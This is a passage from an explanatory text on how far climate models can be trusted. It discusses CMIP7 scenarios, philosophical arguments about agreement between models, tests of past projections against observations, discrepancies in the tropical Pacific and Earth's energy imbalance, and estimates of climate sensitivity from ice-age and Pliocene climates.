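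Researchers usually measure model uncertainty by comparing the models in CMIP. They can also run one model many times with different parameter values, but such perturbed-parameter ensembles cover only part of the uncertainty, because every run shares the same formulas. The CMIP models cover more, but they are the models that centres happened to build, not a random sample of possible models. If 80% of them project a drier Spain, the probability of a drier Spain is not necessarily 80%.

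The spread between models' results can also be too small. If all modelling centres tuned to the same few targets, their results would converge without anyone having learned more about the climate. Hourdin and colleagues warn that this would hide the uncertainty, and they want centres to keep their different approaches.

In earlier scenario runs, modellers prescribed the amount of CO2 in the air, but in most CMIP7 scenario runs they will prescribe emissions. The model will then calculate how much of the CO2 stays in the air and how much the oceans and plants absorb. Models differ on this, so the range of warming for a given scenario may widen. The wider range would better reflect the uncertainty about the real carbon cycle.

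### Scenarios as if-then statements

Climate projections are conditional because nobody can predict what people will emit. Scientists choose several possible emissions paths and calculate the climate that would follow from each.

The paths come from integrated assessment models, which combine assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy to calculate emissions and land use for each year. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven of these paths. "Net zero" in the table means people remove as much CO2 from the air as they add.

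| Scenario | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| High | Countries weaken or abandon climate policy, and emissions are as high as is plausible |
| High-to-Low | Emissions follow roughly the High path until mid-century, then fall to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Medium | The policies in force in 2025 continue, with no new ones |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger policy comes late, and CO2 emissions reach net zero around 2100 |
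| Low | CO2 emissions reach net zero around 2070, and warming is likely to stay below 2 °C |
| Very Low | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible, and warming passes 1.5 °C but returns below it by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5 °C by more, and large-scale removal of CO2 then brings it down |

The projections depend on assumptions about more than emissions. The scenarios include average volcanic activity in every future year, although real eruptions come at irregular intervals and cool the planet for a year or two. They also leave out any harm from climate change to farming, economic growth or energy use. This is deliberate, because other researchers use the resulting climates to estimate that harm and would otherwise count it twice. But it makes the High scenario somewhat artificial, since the harm would be greatest there and might reduce emissions or change policy.

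The organisers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues argue that existing probabilistic forecasts of emissions depend on judgments the field does not widely share. The organisers require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its likelihood is not negligible. They expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, and they do not present even the Medium scenario as the most likely future.

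The new High scenario is lower than SSP5-8.5, the top scenario of the previous phase. Critics had long argued that SSP5-8.5 was unrealistic, and Van Vuuren and colleagues now call such high emissions implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and the recent trend in emissions. Even the new scenario requires the spread of renewables to slow substantially. It also uses more fossil fuel than companies can profitably extract from known reserves today, though less than the estimated total in the ground.

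The bottom of the range has also moved up. Emissions in the 2020s have been too high for the world to still follow many of the earlier low-emission paths, so some overshoot of 1.5 °C now appears unavoidable. Preliminary estimates from a simple climate model put warming in 2100 between about 1.5 °C and almost 3.5 °C across the seven scenarios.

Those figures are central estimates. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of groups that build integrated assessment models, notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain. The top scenario is lower because energy and policy have changed, not because the climate has been found to be less sensitive to CO2. Older projections based on SSP5-8.5 are still valid for the emissions they assume, but those emissions have become much less likely.

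### What agreement between models shows

When many models give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right if the models have different sources of error. The physicist Jean Perrin relied on this reasoning in the early twentieth century, when he used thirteen different methods to establish Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. His methods had different sources of error, so they were very unlikely to all agree on a wrong value.

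Climate models are only partly independent of each other. Many are variants of other models, and their developers have similar training and share code and ideas about how to represent clouds. Limited computing power also means that all the models leave out or simplify many of the same small-scale processes. If a shared simplification is wrong, all the models may be wrong in the same way.

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined several arguments for trusting agreement between models and found that none of them works for today's models. Parker concluded that when the models agree on an interesting hypothesis about future climate, scientists cannot infer from this that the hypothesis is likely to be true, that they should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. The hypothesis may still be well supported,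 but only by something other than the agreement.

The temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific, for example, has strengthened, but anyone relying on the agreement between most simulations would have expected it to weaken.

A year before Parker's paper, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, defended a different kind of inference from agreement among models. Lloyd considered 14 models that reproduced twentieth-century warming in 58 simulations. The models represented clouds, oceans and other processes differently, but all of them included the effect of greenhouse gases on the planet's energy budget, which Lloyd calls their common causal core. Lloyd argued that the models' success in matching the observed warming, despite their other differences, supports the idea that greenhouse gases cause warming in the real world.

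Agreement among these models is only part of the evidence. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015), which gives a fuller version of the argument, compares them with 19 simulations that included only natural causes, such as volcanoes. Those simulations also agreed with one another, but they showed too little warming. Lloyd therefore also requires that the models' results match observations, and that there be independent evidence for both the models' common core and the assumptions on which they differ. Independent evidence for the core is easy to find, because laboratory experiments on how CO2 absorbs heat go back to the nineteenth century.

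Lloyd and Parker disagree less than it may seem, because Lloyd is arguing about the causes of past warming and Parker about predictions. Lloyd also accepts that many climate models are not independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence in the way that the agreement among Perrin's results did. A cause can be well established but of little use for prediction. Lloyd's example is measles, where exposure to the virus explains every case but, in Lloyd's account, only a small percentage of the people exposed fall ill.

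In this argument, Lloyd treats each model as a randomly chosen member of a family of possible models, while acknowledging that the available models are a convenience sample. If they all share an error outside the causal core, varying the other assumptions will not expose it. Such an error hardly matters to the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because laboratory physics supports that claim without any climate model. It matters more when estimating how much warming those gases have caused, since models with different sensitivities can match the same record.

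In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that critics have put too much weight on the independence of models. Suppose a model is twice as likely to give an ECS between 1.5 and 4.5 °C if the true value lies in that range as if it lies outside. One such result doubles the odds that the true value is in the range, and a second from a fully independent model doubles them again. If the second model is an exact copy of the first, its result adds nothing. Most pairs of climate models presumably fall between these cases, so their agreement would provide some support, though less than if the models were fully independent.

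This works only if each model is more likely to give a result in the range when the true value is in that range than when it is not. Dethier considers this a very weak requirement, since a model that failed it would do worse than a coin toss at yes-or-no questions. Parker had argued that even this is not safe to assume, because today's models leave out potentially important processes and share risky simplifications.

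Dethier reaches a conclusion close to Parker's with a different argument. Suppose that every model gives an ECS between 2.5 and 4 °C. All the results then fall between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and also between 2 and 5 °C. This agreement is a reason to think that ECS lies inside each range rather than outside it, but not a reason to prefer one range to the other. Most open questions in climate science are of this second kind. Researchers already know that the planet will warm, and want to know whether 3 °C or 4 °C is the better estimate. Dethier argues that answering such questions requires using the models in some way other than checking whether their results agree.

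## Testing models against the measured record

The obvious way to test a climate model is to compare its output with thermometer and satellite records. In a *hindcast*, researchers simulate a period whose outcome they already know, usually from 1850 to the present, and give the model the greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and air pollution of those years. Most models reproduce the rise in global temperature fairly well, but their developers already knew the record, and some tuned their models to match it. Projections published decades ago are a better test, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

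### Using the same data twice

Many climate scientists hold that if modellers tuned a model to an observation, its match with that observation cannot build confidence in the model, because counting the match as support would use the data twice. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl 2013) quotes this view from sources including a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report, and argues that it is too sweeping.

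If each setting of a model's parameters is treated as a separate hypothesis, then data that make some settings more probable than others both calibrate the model and provide evidence for those settings. Few people would object to that. People disagree about whether the same data can also support one type of model over another.

Steele and Werndl compare a straight line, y = at + b, with a curve, y = at² + b. In both, a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 versions of each type. Suppose the observations at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, and the typical error is 1. The best-fitting line (a = 2, b = 1) passes through all three points, while the best-fitting curve (a = 1, b = 1) gives 2, 5 and 10. If all 16 versions of a type are equally plausible beforehand, the data are about 250 times as probable under the line as under the curve. The same three observations therefore set the parameters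 and favour the line over the curve, with no data held back.

The general rule for the probability of evidence E under a type of model L is:

Pr(E | L) = Σ Pr(E | Lᵢ) × Pr(Lᵢ | L)

Each Lᵢ is one version of the model, and Pr(Lᵢ | L) is its plausibility before anyone looks at the evidence. One type of model can do better than another because its versions fit the data better on average, or because the versions that fit are more plausible to begin with.

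In 2002 Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann compared climate simulations that included both natural and human influences with simulations that included only human ones. They used the same temperature records to estimate the cooling from aerosols and to choose between the two types. All the best-fitting simulations included natural influences, and their aerosol forcing lay between 0 and −1.5 W/m².

The argument does not make every hindcast evidence for its model. As the earlier tuning example showed, a model with an ECS of 3.1 K and one with an ECS of 5 K can both match past warming. The record is then equally probable under both, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

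Steele and Werndl also describe several situations in which past data do fail to support a model. If modellers have already used the temperature record to decide which models deserve attention, they cannot count it again as support for those models. Steele and Werndl compare this with a detective who names a suspect because of an earring at the crime scene and then cites the earring as further proof. Past data may also have little bearing on a future climate that works differently, as Stainforth and colleagues argued. And to judge whether the evidence supports a model outright, and not just against one rival, scientists would need to know how probable that evidence would be under models nobody has thought of. Setting aside part of the record for testing does not solve any of these problems.

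The value of a hindcast depends on how easily the model could have failed it. Outsiders cannot easily judge this when modellers have not said what they tuned the model to match.

### Seventeen old projections

Nobody can tune a model to temperatures that have not happened yet. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with later measurements. Each comparison runs from the projection's publication to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. The early projections came from simple energy-balance models, and the first from a full global model dates from 1988.

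Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four of the others were too high and three were too low.

Some of these errors had little to do with climate physics. To project temperature, a modeller in the 1970s also had to guess how much CO2 people would emit, and eight of the 17 projections used forcings clearly stronger or weaker than the real ones. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, which asks how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

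implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the increase in human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled CO2, set at 3.7 W/m². By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. They ran one model with three scenarios. Scenario A was meant as a high extreme and Scenario C as a low one, with drastic cuts in emissions. They called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible.

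| Scenario | Growth in forcing | Warming to 2017 | Implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster than the real forcing | Too much | Consistent |
| B | 27% faster | About 54% too much | Consistent |
| C | Roughly none after 2000 | Too little | Too high |

Round numbers can illustrate the correction for Scenario B. Suppose the world warmed by 0.50 K while forcing rose by 1.10 W/m². The implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.50 / 1.10, or 1.7 K. Scenario B would then have 0.77 K of warming and 1.40 W/m² of forcing, which gives a TCR of 2.0 K. It would overestimate warming by 54% but TCR by only about 21%, which is within the uncertainty. Most of the excess forcing came from methane and from halocarbons, the group of gases that includes the CFCs once used in refrigerators.

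The correction fails for Scenario C because its formula works only when forcing rises fairly steadily. When forcing stops rising, the planet keeps warming for decades because the oceans take that long to adjust, so ΔT grows while ΔF does not, and the ratio ΔT/ΔF becomes too large.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. disputed the favourable verdict, saying that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He was commenting on *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), an account of the study by Gavin Schmidt, one of its authors. Pielke had also argued in 2008 that the IPCC's successive projections could not all have been right, because they were inconsistent with one another.

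Pielke's first point is correct for the temperatures in Scenarios A and B, and it would have mattered to anyone who planned around them. It is a much weaker objection to the model's physics, since the model was responding to gases that people did not emit. In his second point, Pielke identifies a real limit of the test. The uncertainties are so wide that several different projections can be consistent with the observations, so passing does not show that a model is very accurate.

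### Right answers from cancelling errors

Several projections from the 1970s got the temperature right partly by luck, because two errors largely cancelled. The models had the air reach its final temperature as soon as the forcing changed, which ignored the heat that the oceans absorb and made the warming too fast. They also included CO2 as the only greenhouse gas, which made the forcing too small.

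Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The projections averaged 0.69 both on temperature over time and on implied transient climate response (TCR). J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection is the clearest example of the two scores differing, with 0.91 on temperature over time and only 0.41 on implied TCR.

Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider's 1971 projection had the worst score on temperature, 0.19. According to Schmidt, its sensitivity was very low mainly because it left out the cooling of the stratosphere and the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider identified the problems in 1975, and his 1981 calculation with Starley Thompson was far more accurate. The scientists corrected the error by improving the physics, years before there was enough warming to reveal it.

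The record is good evidence that the models had the basic relation between forcing and global temperature about right. The 1970s projections are especially impressive because the world was then thought to have been cooling for decades, so nobody could have produced them by extending a recent trend. But the 17 projections are not all independent, since three came from Hansen's model. They also cover only global temperature, during a period of fairly steady forcing. And because nobody knows the real aerosol forcing very well, the implied-TCR test is easier to pass.

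### Newer models and recent warming

Hausfather has since compared newer models with temperatures up to 2025, in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025). The average of the CMIP3 models, which modellers ran around 2004, matches the observed rate of warming since 1970 almost exactly. The CMIP5 average, from around 2011, warms about 10% too fast. The CMIP6 average, from around 2020, warms 23–25% too fast, because some CMIP6 models have an ECS above 5 K.

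Most of that period is a hindcast for CMIP6, so the newest models do worse than their predecessors at reproducing warming that their developers already knew about. This suggests that many groups did not tune their models closely to the record, which fits the survey in which 30% of modellers said they would not consider doing so.

The order of the three model generations reverses in the most recent years. The world has warmed faster than nearly all the CMIP3 simulations since the early 2000s, and faster than 95% of the CMIP5 simulations over about the past 18 years. The CMIP6 average has been close to the observed rate since the mid-2000s.

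Recent warming does not yet show that the more sensitive models were right. The world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and ended soon after an El Niño. A study summarised in ICCI's *Significant Increase in Global Warming Rate Since 2015, Even with Natural Variability* (2026) adjusted for such fluctuations and still found warming of around 0.35 °C per decade since 2015, compared with just under 0.2 °C before. So some of the acceleration appears to be real, though its size is uncertain.

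Scientists have misread a short trend before. Between 1998 and 2012, warming seemed to pause while models simulated continued warming. Some of the gap came from missing measurements in the fast-warming Arctic, and some from a temporary fluctuation in the tropical Pacific. People also often compared the observations with the average of many simulations, which smooths out the natural fluctuations still present in the observed record. Researchers need to check whether the observed trend falls within the spread of individual simulations.

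### A scorecard beyond global temperature

A model could get the global temperature right and still be wrong about rain or winds. Simpson and colleagues reviewed the evidence on 27 observed or simulated trends and sorted them into four groups.

| Verdict | Number | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | Most models get the direction and the size right | The southern jet stream moved towards the pole as the ozone layer thinned, then stopped as ozone began to recover |
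| Partial success | 7 | Models get the direction right but not the size | Rainfall differences between wet and dry parts of the tropics have grown more than in most simulations |
| Discrepancy | 6 | Models and observations disagree | The air near the ground in dry regions has not become moister, although models say it should have |
| Uncertain | 4 | The data are poor, natural fluctuations are large, or models may be right for the wrong reasons | Central Eurasia has warmed little or even cooled in winter |

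The reviewers did not pick the 27 trends at random, so the ten successes do not show how often models get trends right in general. Simpson and colleagues point out that a discrepancy is probably easier to publish than a success, and that researchers who check enough variables, regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

The humidity discrepancy shows that an assumption can hold globally but fail locally. Models correctly reproduce the rise in total atmospheric water vapour, which is the basis of the water vapour feedback. But in dry regions they simulate humidity near the ground rising almost as fast as thermodynamics allows, while observations show no rise on average. The global result supports the estimate of warming, but anyone studying drought or fire would need accurate humidity for dry regions.

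When a model and the observations disagree, the model's physics may not be to blame. Simpson and colleagues list five possible causes:

- The model responds wrongly to the forcings.
- The model's natural fluctuations are too large or too small. If they are too small, the observed trend can fall outside the simulations even when the response to forcing is right.
- The modellers supplied the wrong forcings. CMIP5 models missed a weakening of northern summer storms that CMIP6 models reproduce, and part of the reason may be better data on aerosols.
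- The observations are wrong. Early satellite and balloon data showed little warming of the lower atmosphere, and later corrections brought them closer to the models.
- The comparison itself is unfair.

One unfair comparison involved the coldest day of each winter. An earlier study had found that these days were getting colder across the northern mid-latitudes, contrary to the models. Russell Blackport and colleagues then found that many weather stations in the warmer, southern part of the region had stopped reporting, and the resulting shift toward stations in colder places had created a false cooling trend. A like-for-like comparison shows that the coldest days have warmed slightly, well within the range of the simulations.

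A model's agreement with the measured record can be misleading. Among CMIP5 simulations, only those with too much global warming lost as much Arctic sea ice as the real world did. With the right amount of warming, they would have lost too little ice.

### The tropical Pacific

The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific, where the water is normally warm in the west and cooler in the east. In most models, the east warms more and this contrast weakens, but since 1979 part of the eastern Pacific has cooled and the contrast has strengthened. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 simulations and found only one with a trend as strong as the central estimate from observations, and only 20 with a trend stronger than the lowest estimate. Natural fluctuations are large in this region, but they are very unlikely to explain the whole gap if the models represent them properly.

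This affects global warming because λ depends on where the ocean warms. Warming in the western Pacific heats the air high above the whole tropics. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, that warm air acts as a lid that traps moisture near the surface and helps low clouds form. The clouds reflect sunlight, so the planet gains less heat. When the eastern Pacific warms, the lid weakens and the clouds thin. Climate scientists call this dependence on location the *pattern effect*.

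In *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) calculated the effective sensitivity of eight models for 1981–2014. This is the warming that doubled CO2 would eventually cause if the feedbacks of those years continued. Simulations with an effective sensitivity near 2 K warmed at about the observed rate of 0.18 °C per decade, and those with higher values warmed too fast.

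The models warmed too fast largely because their oceans had the wrong temperature pattern, so the mismatch alone does not show that the real climate is not very sensitive. Armour and colleagues used simulations from the atmospheric part of each model with the observed ocean temperatures imposed on it. Even models with a high ECS then had a low effective sensitivity, in line with the observed warming, although their long-run sensitivity had not changed.

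The warming equation from the discussion of tuning, T = F / (λ + κ), gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose forcing grows by 0.5 W/m² per decade, κ is 0.7, and the long-run λ is 1.3, which corresponds to an ECS of 3.1 K. The planet then warms by 0.25 K per decade. If the pattern of ocean warming temporarily raises λ to 2.0, the rate falls to 0.19 K per decade, although the ECS is still 3.1 K.

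Future warming therefore depends partly on whether the pattern lasts. If the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean eventually warm more, as most scientists expect, λ will fall and global warming will speed up. *Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* estimates that if forcing stayed at its present level, the warming that followed would be over 2 K with the pattern effect and 1.31 K without it, though the difference depends on which record of ocean temperatures researchers use. The pattern effect also makes it harder to narrow the range of TCR using recent warming.

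The Pacific also gives reason to doubt the models' success on global temperature. In simulations of 1979 to 2023, those with less warming in the eastern Pacific had less global warming. The eastern Pacific has warmed only a little, yet the world has warmed more than this relationship would predict. A model that matched the observed Pacific warming might therefore warm too little globally, so the Pacific error may be offsetting another.

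Nobody has settled why models get the Pacific wrong. One possible cause is the Southern Ocean, which has cooled slightly since 1979 while most models show it warming. In experiments that artificially cool the Southern Ocean, the cooling spreads into the South Pacific. Adding Antarctic meltwater to one model brought its pattern of ocean warming closer to the observed one. The other main possible cause is the models' average climate. Many models have a false second band of heavy rain south of the equator, the same error that tuning cannot remove.

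Finer grids may help with both. A report from CMIP (2026) on its conference that year describes a model with grid boxes about 10 km wide in the ocean and 25 km wide in the atmosphere. The model reproduced past sea-level trends considerably better than coarser versions did, including in the tropical Pacific. Other groups found similar improvements in simulated ocean temperature. Robb Jnglin Wills argued that the false rain band keeps changes at higher latitudes from reaching the tropics, and that finer grids help because they shrink it.

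This is promising, but researchers have tested only a few models at such resolution. A finer grid also changes many processes at once, so a better match does not show which process the coarser model got wrong.

### The energy imbalance

The second large mismatch is in the Earth's energy imbalance. *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues, 2025) reports that the imbalance reached 1.8 W/m² in 2023, twice what climate models predicted. Up to 2020, the best models could only just reproduce the rate of increase. Given the data since then, Mauritsen and colleagues have little doubt that the real trend is outside the range of the models' natural fluctuations.

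*Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) compares the trend with those of the pre-industrial climate. Satellites recorded an increase of 0.44 W/m² per decade from 2001 to 2025, far larger than any 25-year trend in a pre-industrial reconstruction from natural archives. In simulations of the past millennium, the satellite trend is at the 97th percentile, so it would be rare but possible without human influence.

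The increase is puzzling because a warmer planet loses more heat, which should reduce the imbalance N in the equation N = F − λT. The world warmed by about 0.6 K between 2001 and 2024, or 0.25 K per decade. With a λ of 1.3, this should have lowered N by about 0.33 W/m² per decade. For N to rise by 0.44 instead, the forcing must have grown by about 0.77 W/m² per decade.

*Observation-based estimate of Earth's effective radiative forcing* gives a more careful estimate of 0.71 ± 0.21. It also starts from the measured temperature and imbalance, so it does not independently confirm the simple sum. If λ were smaller, less forcing would be needed, so scientists cannot use these two measurements alone to tell strong forcing from weak resistance to warming.

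Most of the extra energy comes from sunlight that the Earth no longer reflects. A leading explanation is that the air has become cleaner as China has cut its pollution and ships have had to use cleaner fuel. With fewer aerosols, clouds have fewer and larger droplets and reflect less light. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) estimated this effect from satellite data and found that it contributed substantially to the rising imbalance. Clouds may also be thinning in response to the warming itself, or because of the pattern of ocean temperatures.

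If cleaner air is the main cause, the imbalance should grow more slowly once pollution levels off. If warming is removing the clouds, the effect will continue, and the climate is probably more sensitive than it is in most models.

In February 2026 Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues published a comparison of 15 models with satellite data for 2001–2024. The models absorbed too little sunlight, particularly after 2010, and the gap remained under every emissions scenario. Yukimoto said in Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* that models may misrepresent how clouds respond to aerosols, and that the results contradict the idea that clouds are reacting to warming. Tianle Yuan, who was not involved in the study, called the analysis solid but said uncertainties remain.

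Douville and Allan (2026), in *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth's Energy Imbalance*, found that most CMIP6 models underestimate the growth of the energy imbalance between 1985 and 2023 but overestimate the warming. Adding more forcing to the models would reduce the error in the imbalance but increase the error in the warming. The real planet seems to be storing more heat per degree of surface warming than the simulated ones. Possible reasons include the ocean pattern, errors in the aerosol data and a satellite record that is still short, and Douville and Allan do not claim to have separated them.

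The record imbalance of 2023 is easier to explain than the trend. At the CMIP conference, Ko Tsuchida showed that models can produce a similar one-year jump when a long La Niña gives way to an El Niño while external forcing is rising. The imbalance fell in 2024, and Mauritsen and colleagues wrote that the coming years would show whether it stayed lower. It rose to a new record in 2025.

Scientists will need many more years of measurements to settle the cause, and those measurements are at risk. Four sets of instruments now measure the Earth's reflected sunlight and emitted heat from ageing satellites. NASA plans to launch a successor, Libera, in 2027, and within a decade it will probably be the only one left. Successive instruments must overlap so that researchers can calibrate one against the next. If Libera failed with nothing else in orbit, they could not reliably join the old record to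 a new one. As of 2025, there were no formal plans for a mission to follow it.

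## Past climates as tests of models

The thermometer record covers at most about 1.5 °C of warming, but the planet has been through much larger changes. About 20,000 years ago it was about 5 or 6 °C colder than just before industrialisation, and about 3 million years ago it was 3 or 4 °C warmer. Past changes like these are the only large climate changes with a known outcome. They are a harder test than a hindcast of the past century, because most modelling centres tune their models to modern observations, not to evidence from ancient climates. Climate scientists use them as stand-ins for a future they cannot observe, much as some alignment researchers use small AI models.

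Nobody measured these climates, so researchers who use the relation T = F/λ have to infer both the temperature change and the forcing from evidence preserved in sediment and ice.

### From mud to temperature

A *proxy* is something measurable today that depended on the climate when it formed. One of the most widely used comes from marine algae that make alkenones, fatty molecules with 37 carbon atoms in a chain. In warmer water the algae make more alkenones with two double bonds and fewer with three. The molecules sink when the algae die, and they can last for millions of years in the seabed. Researchers drill out a core of mud, measure the share of molecules with two double bonds, and convert it with a formula fitted to modern samples. A common version is:

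U = 0.033 × T + 0.044

U is the share with two double bonds and T is the temperature of the sea surface in °C. If U is 0.60 in a layer from the ice age and 0.70 at the top of the core, the water warmed from 16.8 to 19.9 °C. Modern samples scatter around the line by about 1.5 °C, so one core gives only a rough idea of a 3 °C change. The formula also stops working in seas warmer than about 29 °C, because U cannot exceed 1.

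Averaging over many cores reduces random scatter, but not an error that all the cores share. Researchers therefore compare proxies that are prone to different errors. For example, the shells of some plankton contain more magnesium when the water is warmer, but salinity and seawater chemistry also affect the amount of magnesium.

A different method uses inert gases such as xenon. Cold water dissolves more of these gases, so a colder ocean leaves less of them in the air, and bubbles in old ice preserve samples of that air. Seltzer, Davidson and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Global ocean cooling of 2.3°C during the last glacial maximum* to estimate that the ice-age ocean was 2.27 ± 0.46 °C colder than the pre-industrial one. This is an average over all depths. The surface cooled more, since deep water is close to freezing even in a warm period.

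To get from scattered cores to a global map, researchers now use *data assimilation*, which combines proxies with model simulations. For a single site it works like this:

new estimate = model value + K × (proxy value − model value)

K is the variance of the model values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the proxy error. Suppose simulations give 4 °C of warming at a site, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the proxy gives 6 °C with an error of 1.5 °C. K is then 4/(4 + 2.25), or 0.64, and the new estimate is 5.3 °C. The method extends the correction to places without cores using how temperatures in different regions vary together across the simulations. The finished map is therefore not fully independent of the models that researchers may want to test with it.

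### The Last Glacial Maximum

The Last Glacial Maximum was the coldest part of the last ice age, about 19,000 to 23,000 years ago. Ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. The climate was fairly stable for thousands of years, so the energy imbalance was close to zero and T = F/λ applies.

The greenhouse gases are the most certain part of the forcing, because bubbles in Antarctic ice preserve samples of the air from that time. That air contained about 190 parts per million of CO2, compared with 284 in 1850. The formula from earlier gives a forcing of 5.35 × ln(190/284) = −2.15 W/m². The other parts are less certain. Researchers estimate the size of the ice sheets from past sea levels and modelling, then calculate how much sunlight the ice reflected. They estimate vegetation from a patchy pollen record, and dust from a few ice cores and sediments.

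Sherwood and colleagues arrived at these values:

| Cause | Forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| CO2, including quick adjustments | −2.3 |
| Methane and nitrous oxide | −0.85 |
| Ice sheets and lower sea level | −3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Vegetation | −1.1 ± 0.6 |
| Dust | −1.0 ± 1.0 |
| Total | −8.4 ± 2 |

Ice sheets are treated here as a forcing, although they also respond to temperature over thousands of years. The standard definition of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) leaves out changes in ice sheets, so their effect has to be counted separately from the feedbacks that ECS includes.

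With a cooling of 5 K, λ is 8.4/5, or about 1.7, and a forcing of 4.0 W/m² from doubled CO2 gives a sensitivity of 2.4 K. The uncertainty in the forcing alone gives a range of about 1.9 to 3.1 K. In newer reconstructions the cooling is nearer 6 K, which raises the simple estimate to 2.8 K.

### Why ice-age feedbacks differ from future ones

That calculation assumes λ was the same in the ice age as it will be in a warmer future. Many researchers have thought that colder climates are less sensitive. Friedrich (2016), for example, found much higher sensitivity in the warm phases of a 784,000-year temperature reconstruction. When Sherwood and colleagues allowed for such an effect and for the oceans' slow response, the best-fitting sensitivity rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 K.

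They did not allow for the pattern effect, which turns out to matter more. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, took four reconstructions of ice-age ocean temperatures and imposed them on atmospheric models, along with the pattern expected from doubled CO2. They used five models but ran only two of them with every reconstruction. In each run they compared the change in the planet's energy budget with the change in temperature to calculate λ.

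All five models had a smaller λ with the ice-age pattern, so the climate was more sensitive to ice-age forcing than it is to CO2. The North American ice sheet strongly cooled the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where more low clouds formed, reflecting sunlight and adding to the cooling. Doubling CO2 today would not involve such an ice sheet, so part of the ice-age cooling is a poor guide to future warming.

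Cooper and colleagues estimate that λ is 0.37 ± 0.23 higher in the modern climate than it was in the ice age. With 6 K of cooling, λ was about 1.4 in the ice age, which makes it about 1.77 today and lowers the simple estimate of sensitivity from 2.8 to 2.3 K. Their full calculation gives a median of 2.4 K from the ice age alone, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 5.0 K. The correction depends on the reconstructions. In one extreme subset, which shows much of the Southern Ocean as warmer during the ice age than before industrialisation, one of the models gave a correction in the opposite direction. Other evidence makes such warmth unlikely.

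λ also changes with the planet's average temperature, whatever the pattern. Eisenman and Armour (2024), in *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, started a model from the pre-industrial climate and changed its CO2 by 1% a year, up to 16 times the starting level in one run and down to 1/175 of it in another. Global temperature ranged over 59 K. The simulated climate was most stable about 2 K below its pre-industrial temperature. Warming made it more sensitive, mainly because of clouds, and so did stronger cooling, mainly because of ice and the lapse rate. About 15 K below the pre-industrial level, λ fell to zero and ice began to spread irreversibly towards the equator.

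If this is right, feedbacks at 5 K below the pre-industrial temperature were fairly similar to those near it, and Sherwood and colleagues overcorrected for the colder climate. But the result comes from a single model, CESM2, which has simulated the ice age poorly.

### The Pliocene

The warm period usually chosen as a guide to a warming world is the middle of the Pliocene, about 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, the most recent time when CO2 was close to today's level. The continents were nearly where they are now, but Greenland and West Antarctica had much less ice, and sea level was perhaps 20 metres higher.

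The Pliocene record is much poorer, though. Continuous ice cores go back only 800,000 years, so researchers estimate Pliocene CO2 from boron in fossil shells, which depends on the seawater's acidity. Sherwood and colleagues used 375 ± 25 parts per million. An error of that size matters because the forcing was small. If CO2 was 350 parts per million and only greenhouse gases contributed, 3 K of warming would imply a sensitivity of about 6.5 K. After allowing for ice sheets and vegetation, their central estimate of sensitivity was 3.2 K.

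Dating is also a problem. Tierney, King and colleagues (2025), in *Pliocene Warmth and Patterns of Climate Change Inferred From Paleoclimate Data Assimilation*, averaged each core over half a million years, which mixes warmer and colder phases. If they had kept only the data securely dated to one well-studied warm phase, they would have had 39 sites instead of 88. They also had to correct for the drift of the seabed, which had carried one site about 3 degrees north since the early Pliocene.

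In one reconstruction, the mid-Pliocene was 4.1 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, about a degree more than in earlier estimates. Taken at face value, this implies an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 4.8 °C, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 9.9 °C, which would make the worst projections for this century more likely.

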